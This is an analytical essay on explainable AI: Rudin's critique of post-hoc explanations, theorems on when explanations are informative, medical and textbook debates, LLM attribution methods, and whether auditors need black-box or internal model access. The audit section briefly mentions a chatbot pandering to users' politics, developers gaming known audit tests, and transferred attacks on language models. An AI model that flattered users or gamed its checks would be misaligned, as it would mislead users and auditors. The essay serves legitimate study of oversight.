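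On tabular data with meaningful features, a good interpretable model is often nearly as accurate as a black box and sometimes more accurate, but nobody can assume this in advance. None of these comparisons weakens the 2016 argument about text, images and audio. Rudin makes the modest proposal that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Such reports would settle individual cases, and requiring them is compatible with the 2016 paper's position.

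### Does an explanation have to be perfect?

Rudin begins her argument about reliability by claiming that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong." An explanation that matched everything the black box computes would be the same as the black box, so one could use the explanation and discard the original. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere.

This argument is convincing for a surrogate meant to stand in for the whole model. But an explanation can be true and incomplete. In the earlier example of "This is not bad.", the statement "deleting 'bad' lowers the output from 1 to 0" is exactly right, even though it couldn't replace the classifier. Rudin gives a similar case. A lender's model might contain hundreds of combinations of conditions, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan, but the applicant needs to see only the one that applied. Her objection applies more strongly to LIME's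 linear surrogate, which often gets even the original prediction slightly wrong.

Her next example is an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. She argues that because a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the explanations, and so nobody can trust the black box either. But a user who has both models can run them on the same case and see whether they agree. And even if the explanations can't be trusted, there can be other grounds for trusting a black box, such as its record on new cases.

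How much the remaining errors matter depends on the use. A developer can test an explanation before relying on it. If LIME indicates that a classifier relies on snow, the developer can photograph a husky in snow and see how the classifier labels it. A defendant who gets a wrong explanation of a risk score may have no way to test it. Imperfect fidelity therefore rules out some uses, especially those where no one will check the explanation, but not others.

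A more serious problem is that an explanation can match the model's outputs and still name the wrong feature, as in the sneezing and headache example. Rudin gives the example of models that predict rearrest, most of which use age and criminal history but do not use race directly. Because these features are correlated with race in her data, a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black".

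A surrogate can agree with a model on most predictions while using different information. Suppose a model predicts arrest for anyone with more than three past offences. Two groups are the same size, and 90% of people in the first have more than three, compared with 10% in the second. A surrogate that uses only group membership can then agree with the model on 90% of people, even though the model never receives that information.

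Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. It fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused the tool of depending on race. COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so the linear model may have used race to make up for its poor fit.

Rudin's example counts most strongly against surrogates fitted to existing records. An investigator who can query the model can change one feature at a time, and would find that adding offences changes the prediction while changing the group does not. LIME makes queries of this kind, an advantage of perturbation that the example leaves out. But LIME can still credit irrelevant features, as Amoukou and Brunel found, and a developer can deliberately build a model so that explanations of this kind mislead.

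Even a correct explanation may contain very little information. Rudin shows an image classifier's saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the output. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not why it gave one label rather than the other.

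Lipton warned at the 2016 workshop that people who design explanations to satisfy users may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He compared this to university admissions, where officials have cited qualities such as leadership to disguise racial discrimination.

But he was just as sceptical about the alternative. The weight of a feature in a linear model depends on which other features are in the model, so a reader can see the weight exactly and still draw the wrong conclusion about what the feature does. Vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

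Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match neural networks, and that these features can be hard to understand. Rudin's argument therefore depends largely on her condition that the features be meaningful.

### What one explanation can reveal about a model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask whether an explanation tells people anything new, rather than whether it is faithful to the model. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction, their extreme case, is perfectly faithful but useless.

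Suppose the user knows that the model $f$ belongs to some set of functions $\mathcal{F}$, for example all decision trees with at most three levels. Learning the prediction $f(x_0)$ narrows this to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, the functions that give the same output at $x_0$. The explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, the functions that would also receive the same explanation there. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if

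$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}),\qquad R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\right]$$

$R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how varied a set of functions is. To compute it, one draws $n$ random inputs $x_i$, tosses a coin to label each $\sigma_i=+1$ or $-1$, and finds how well the best function in the set matches the labels. $R_n$ is the average over many draws. If the functions left after the explanation can fit random labels as well as the original set could, the explanation has not reduced the range of possible behaviour by this measure, even if it has ruled out a few functions.

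How much a gradient explains depends on what the user already knows about the function $f$. A user who knows that $f$ is a straight line, and learns that $f(2)=5$ and that the slope there is 3, can work out that $f(x)=3x-1$ everywhere. If $f$ could be any differentiable function with values in a fixed range, the user learns almost nothing about the rest of $f$ from the slope at 2, because any such function that passes through the point can be bent within a tiny interval to have that slope and left unchanged elsewhere. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are never informative for this larger set. The same is true of functions that follow a straight line apart from tiny, steep ripples.

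Gradients are informative if the user knows that the model's slopes are limited and can't change too quickly. Knowing only that the slopes are limited is not enough. The researchers prove similar results for SHAP, a popular method that scores features by their Shapley values. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth, if $n$ is large enough.

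Their proofs use exact gradients and exact SHAP values, so computing them more precisely would not help. They treat LIME as an approximation to the gradient and do not analyse its sampling and fitting. They expect many of the gradient results to extend to methods that average over a small neighbourhood, but LIME's neighbourhood can be wide.

These results undercut the claim that any model can be explained, if explaining a model means letting users draw conclusions about inputs other than the one explained. LIME produces a list of weights for any classifier, but what users can conclude from it about other inputs depends on what they already know about the classifier. If they know nothing, a single local explanation supports no such conclusions. Günther and colleagues say their negative results also hold for several explanations together, so collecting more does not by itself solve the problem.

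One solution is to add a guarantee. For models with limited slopes, an explanation becomes informative if it comes with a radius within which the gradient changes only slowly. A rule becomes informative if every input that satisfies it is guaranteed to get the same label. But a strictly model-agnostic approach can't establish such a guarantee for an arbitrary function with a finite number of queries, because the function may behave differently between the points tested. The guarantee has to come from knowledge of the model's form or internals.

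However, an explanation can be "uninformative" in this sense and still be true and useful to the person affected. For additive models, for example, SHAP recovers exactly how much each feature's curve contributes to a prediction, compared with its average contribution. For an applicant who wants to know why their score was low, that is a complete and correct answer. Yet Günther and colleagues prove that it is uninformative if the curves can have any number of steps, because it doesn't constrain the model's behaviour on other applicants. They acknowledge the objection that a local explanation need only account for one decision, but reply that explanation methods examine the model at other inputs anyway, and that it is hard to judge a method on isolated cases.

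The theorems also cover functions that may be much more erratic than a trained model, and researchers have built accurate image classifiers that curve only gently. The definition considers only whether an explanation reveals anything, not how much. The results are therefore a strong reason to reject guarantees for arbitrary models, but a weaker reason to expect explanations of a particular model to fail.

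### The medical defence

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, answer Rudin's dilemma. They argue that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Doctors' accounts of their own judgements often don't match how they reached those judgements, but colleagues rely on the accounts anyway. Scientists likewise learn from idealised models that they know to be false.

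The comparison with doctors shows that an imperfect explanation can have value, but not that it is good enough when there is an alternative. A hospital can sometimes choose a model that is easier to understand, an option it doesn't have with a doctor's mind.

Their most concrete evidence is a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists who used an AI system to find lung lesions in chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps than when they saw only the system's output. In that research, experts with explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Rudin's argument from fidelity would not lead one to expect this benefit. But the experiment did not compare the system with an interpretable model. Hatherley and colleagues also class saliency maps as model-specific, so the experiment supports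 post-hoc explanation but does not show that a method should ignore the model's internals.

Hatherley and colleagues also cite studies that found problems with explanations. In one, explanations that contained no real information produced about as much trust as genuine ones. In others, explanations made people more likely to defer to a machine, or made people and AI together perform worse than they did without explanations. In response, Hatherley and colleagues propose safeguards, such as having doctors commit to a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation, and they accept that explanations may fail to reveal when a model relies on a misleading correlation.

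The radiology result is compatible with the theorems of Günther and colleagues. A radiologist can use a map to check whether the network responded to the suspicious spot or to something irrelevant on this X-ray, without learning what it would do with the next one. The theorems are harder to reconcile with another medical argument, that explanations help doctors predict how a model's output will change when the input changes. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which explanations did improve such predictions. One local explanation could not support such predictions for an arbitrary function. Presumably the models in that study behaved regularly enough for people to extrapolate, and a hospital would need some evidence that its own model does too.

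## How did the argument shape later work on explaining AI?

The position paper's influence is hard to separate from LIME's because later writers often confused the two. Honegger's master's thesis, *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), repeated the position paper's three kinds of flexibility (in model, explanation and representation) but credited them to the longer paper that introduced LIME. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, a survey for practitioners by Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), cited the position paper as its reference for LIME itself. The survey reported 3,236 citations for LIME as of June 2020, but that figure doesn't show how many of the citing authors cared about the argument and how many only about the method.

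Model-agnostic methods are also older than either paper. Carrillo and colleagues list 14 of them, five from before 2016. The most cited is the partial dependence plot of 2001, which shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. The position paper's clearest direct legacy is therefore the terms and reasons that others repeated.

### How the wording spread

Much of the argument's later spread seems to have come through one textbook, Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning*. An early version cited the position paper for the advantages of separating explanation from model, and adopted its three kinds of flexibility as desirable properties of any model-agnostic system. Ribeiro and colleagues had argued for model-agnostic methods over interpretable models. Molnar extended the argument to model-specific methods, which tie people to one type of model and make it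 hard to switch.

Honegger drew heavily on Molnar. He added that model-specific methods usually run faster, and he proposed three tests for comparing explanation methods: identical cases must get identical explanations, different cases must get different ones, and similar cases must get similar ones. By these tests he judged SHAP better than LIME.

However, the tests measure consistency, and a method can be consistent without being faithful to the model. A method that returned each patient's own symptoms as the explanation would pass all three tests without using the model. The second test can even penalise a correct explanation, because two patients who differ only in something that doesn't affect the model's output should get the same explanation.

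In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the textbook's current edition, Molnar still cites the position paper for the advantages of separating explanations from the model. Citing Rudin, he cautions that LIME and SHAP may not be suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions, because they are themselves a kind of model on top of the model. But he considers some other model-agnostic methods very useful for justification because they report the model's actual predictions. One example is the counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Rudin's objection to unfaithful surrogates therefore doesn't apply to every method that the position paper defended.

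Dividing explanation methods into model-agnostic and model-specific ones is now standard. Carrillo and colleagues call it a common way to classify methods, and Molnar organises his overview partly around it, though he warns that the lines are blurred. Suppose a linear model adds $1,000 to a house's predicted price for every square metre. If the average house is 100 square metres, the size of a 120-square-metre house adds $20,000 to its prediction relative to the average. This figure can be calculated directly from the model's coefficient, but it is also the Shapley value for size, which people usually think of as a model-agnostic explanation.

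Not everyone who used the vocabulary preferred model-agnostic methods. Carrillo and colleagues describe TreeExplainer, a 2020 method that adapts SHAP to models built from decision trees. Its creators returned to a model-specific design because model-agnostic methods can be slow and give results that vary with the sample.

### What the authors did next

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin kept to the black-box approach but moved away from LIME's weighted lists. In 2018 they published Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule. A rule $A$ that holds for the input $x$ qualifies as an anchor if

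$$P\big(f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\;z\text{ satisfies }A\big)\geq\tau$$

where $z$ is a randomly altered input and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.95. In words, the model must nearly always give the same answer as long as the rule holds, whatever happens to the other features. Among the rules that qualify, the method looks for one that covers as many inputs as possible.

Guestrin (2022) compared the two formats in *AI Ethics*, a lecture for Stanford's machine learning course, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. LIME gave five weighted features, including age, marital status and hours worked. The anchor gave a rule with one condition. If the person's education stopped short of high school, the model would predict the lower income with a probability above 0.95.

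Rules also explain the earlier example "This is not bad." better than weights do. If the model's output is positive only when "not" and "bad" are both present, a rule that requires both words is always right, while a rule that requires only "bad" is right half the time if the method keeps or deletes "not" with equal probability. The reader learns that the positive output depends on both words and has no reason to think that "bad" is positive by itself.

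The threshold still allows exceptions. *Methods Overview* describes an anchor as fixing the prediction no matter how many other features change, which is stronger than the condition above. At 0.95, the prediction can change for up to one altered input in twenty, and that share depends on how the method alters inputs. An anchor therefore lacks the exception-free guarantee that would make a rule informative in the sense of Günther and colleagues.

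Even so, anchors can expose strange behaviour. Guestrin showed this with a model that answers questions about pictures. Asked what a mustache was made of, it answered "banana", and it gave the same answer to "What was the head of the US?" Asked to count bananas, it answered "2", as it did to "How many is too many?" Its answers apparently depended on only a word or two of each question.

In other work from 2018, the three authors looked for rewordings that change a model's correct answer. One model called a tray pink when the question used the spelling "color" but green when it used "colour". Developers can act on such findings by adding reworded questions to the training data. The three had conceded in the position paper that model-agnostic explanations were difficult to act on.

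CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Guestrin published with Tongshuang Wu in 2020, tests a language model's behavior without explaining its predictions. A tester lists abilities that the model should have, such as coping with negation, and writes many short inputs with a known expected result. Some tests have a right answer. Others check that the output stays the same when, say, one person's name replaces another, or that it moves in the expected direction when the tester adds a complaint to a review. A failed test shows the model's behavior directly, so there is no explanation whose fidelity must be checked. However, testers find only the faults they think to look for.

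By 2022 Guestrin was teaching both interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, though most of the examples in his lecture were of post-hoc explanations. As one reason to examine models, he gave the case of a patient whom a system had flagged as an overdose risk, and who could not find out why or correct bad data. He ended by listing typical challenges: explanations are too simplistic, unstable, not causal, and not focused on what people need to know for the task.

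Two of these fit poorly with what he and his coauthors wrote in 2016. They had counted the freedom to fit explanations to people's needs as a main advantage, and had thought LIME fairly stable. Six years later, Guestrin evidently thought that methods often weren't fitted to people's needs, though they could be. The last item matters for people like the patient. For example, a weight on hours worked shows how a salary prediction changes with that number, but not whether working longer would raise someone's pay.

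### Language models behind an interface

In 2016, treating a model as a black box was usually a choice, and the argument for it was convenience. Outsiders now have no alternative with many of the leading large language models, which run on company servers. They can only send and receive text, so they can't compute gradients or inspect the network. The company that owns the model can use whatever method works best.

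LIME does not transfer directly to black-box language models. It needs a number for each altered input, but the interface may return only text, which can vary between runs of the same prompt. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* that a model's explanation of its own output can be plausible but unfaithful.

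Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, deal with the randomness by comparing whole sets of answers. Their method swaps one token of the prompt for a close neighbour, meaning a token with a similar embedding. It collects several answers to the original prompt and several to the altered one, converts them all to embeddings, and calculates

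$$E=2A-B-C$$

Here $A$ is the average distance between an answer from one set and an answer from the other, while $B$ and $C$ are the average distances within each set. If the swap has no effect, answers differ as much within the sets as between them, and $E$ is about zero. For example, if $B$ and $C$ are both 0.2 and $A$ is 0.5, then $E$ is 0.6. The method averages the result over several neighbours and estimates how likely such a result would be by chance.

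Swapping tokens avoids much of the broken text that LIME's deletions create, but it measures the effect of replacing a word rather than removing it. If a medical prompt mentions aspirin and the answers barely change when ibuprofen is substituted, "aspirin" gets a low score, even though deleting the word might have changed the advice completely.

Nobody knows the true importance of each token, so Rauba and colleagues relied on illustrations and consistency checks. In a legal contract, words such as "agreement" and "California" had a large effect and "product" had little. In a clinical prompt, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, which they took as a sign that the model was stable. That reading is generous, because a test with too few samples can also miss an effect.

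Rauba and colleagues also compared seven language models. The correlations between the models' rankings of tokens ran from −0.07 to 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14. They conclude that the models are sensitive to different words, which may be true. But they compared the effect sizes on the clinical prompt, and if the rankings come from that prompt too, much of the disagreement could be due to chance. The correlation between the two GPT models stabilized as the number of samples grew, which is some evidence that the scores are repeatable, but not that they are correct.

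Rezaee and colleagues score whole sentences of the prompt by their influence on a chosen sentence of the answer. Their method, ESCI, uses 20,000 queries to collect responses from the language model and trains a surrogate on them. The surrogate assigns a low "energy" $\mathcal{E}$ to prompts and responses that belong together and a higher one to mismatched pairs. A second, smaller network then learns to select sentences by minimizing

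$$\mathcal{E}(\text{selected},\text{target})-\mathcal{E}(\text{rest},\text{target})+\lambda\cdot\text{amount selected}$$

The selected sentences should fit the target sentence, the remaining ones should not, and the last term keeps the selection short. Once trained, ESCI explains a new prompt without querying the language model.

To test it, the researchers had two openly available models, Llama and Gemma, write biographies from lists of facts. They checked how well the new text preserved the target sentence when the model got only the selected facts, and again when it got only the others. They scored this by entailment, which is whether the new text implies the target sentence, and by similarity between sentence embeddings. The faithfulness gap is the score with the selected facts minus the score with the others, and a larger gap is better.

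| Method | Entailment, Llama | Entailment, Gemma | Similarity, Llama | Similarity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.250 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Matching words | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.247 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 | −0.099 | −0.065 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.283 | −0.107 | −0.152 |

Ten years after LIME was invented, the adapted version beat ESCI in all four columns of results. Rezaee and colleagues attribute LIME's lead on similarity to shared wording, but LIME also led on entailment, which they treat as the better standard. They also write that ESCI outperformed the models' own explanations, but this is not true for Gemma on entailment.

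ESCI's real advantage is that it needs fewer queries over many prompts. LIME needed 1,000 queries for a typical prompt of 15 sentences, so after 20 prompts ESCI has saved as many queries as its training used. But it gives up part of what the position paper promised. Unlike LIME, which anyone can apply to a new model immediately, ESCI has to be trained separately for each model, and if the company updates the model, ESCI may still describe the old version.

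### How much must an auditor see?

The same question of access arises when auditors check AI systems on the public's behalf. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare what an auditor could learn from the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's design and the finished model. They argue that an auditor can learn how the system behaves only from the finished model, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave differently. They conclude that auditors should have at least black-box access to the finished model.

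One merit they list is that such audits are model-agnostic, so auditors can develop a standard procedure for many systems instead of devising a new one whenever a developer changes the architecture. This is close to the position paper's point about switching and comparing models. Black-box audits also expose fewer trade secrets, and auditors can run them before a system's release.

For some legal questions, queries may be all an auditor needs. Suppose a rule says that a hiring tool's selection rates for two groups may differ by at most $\eta$. The tool complies if

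$$g(f)=\big|P(\text{selected}\mid\text{group 1})-P(\text{selected}\mid\text{group 2})\big|-\eta\;\leq\;0$$

If the rates are 30% and 22% and $\eta$ is 5 percentage points, $g$ is 3 points and the tool fails. An auditor can estimate both rates by running the tool on a suitable set of applicants. Cen and Alur doubt that New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools requires any stronger access to the model, because the law concerns outcomes and not how the tool reaches them. They add that if the auditor presumes compliance until the evidence shows otherwise, a company has a reason to hand over as little data as possible.

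Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, are more concerned with faults that are rare or hidden. A language model accepts too many inputs to try them all, so a finite number of queries can't guarantee good behaviour without further assumptions. Auditors with access to a model's internals can use gradients to search for inputs that make it fail. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using this method on open models and then transferring the attacks. Auditors who can retrain a model slightly can also check whether it has a dormant harmful ability.

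Casper and colleagues use the example of flattery to show what access to a model's internals could add. An auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. By querying it, she can only collect cases in which it does or doesn't. She would have stronger evidence that it won't pander if she could show that nothing in the network's internal state distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. They admit that the methods for this are imperfect, and that nobody yet knows how to analyse large models thoroughly.

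They are also harsher about explanations, arguing that black-box methods often fail to identify which features cause an output and that a developer can exploit these methods to make a harmful decision look innocent. They respond to concerns about trade secrets by suggesting that auditors could run their analyses through a restricted interface that never releases the model's parameters, or work on the company's premises, as nuclear inspectors do.

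The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient, and cite Casper and colleagues. They also give a good example of why auditors may need more. Around 2017, Facebook gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes in its news feed, which amplified emotional content. The company noticed the problem only in 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the training objective might have asked about it much earlier.

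Researchers still disagree about how far to trust the outputs. Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can fix the system's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument here, and Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation among the problems still to solve.

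Some later results bear on the dispute but do not settle it. The theorems of Günther and colleagues support Casper and colleagues on the limits of queries. But in tests by Rezaee and colleagues, access to internals did not always produce better explanations. Giving LIME the model's token probabilities raised its entailment gap on Llama only from 0.131 to 0.149, and on Gemma a gradient-based version of SHAP reached 0.160, well below the black-box LIME's 0.250. These tests covered one writing task and two fairly small models, and they did not examine the attacks and retraining on which the case for deeper access mostly rests.
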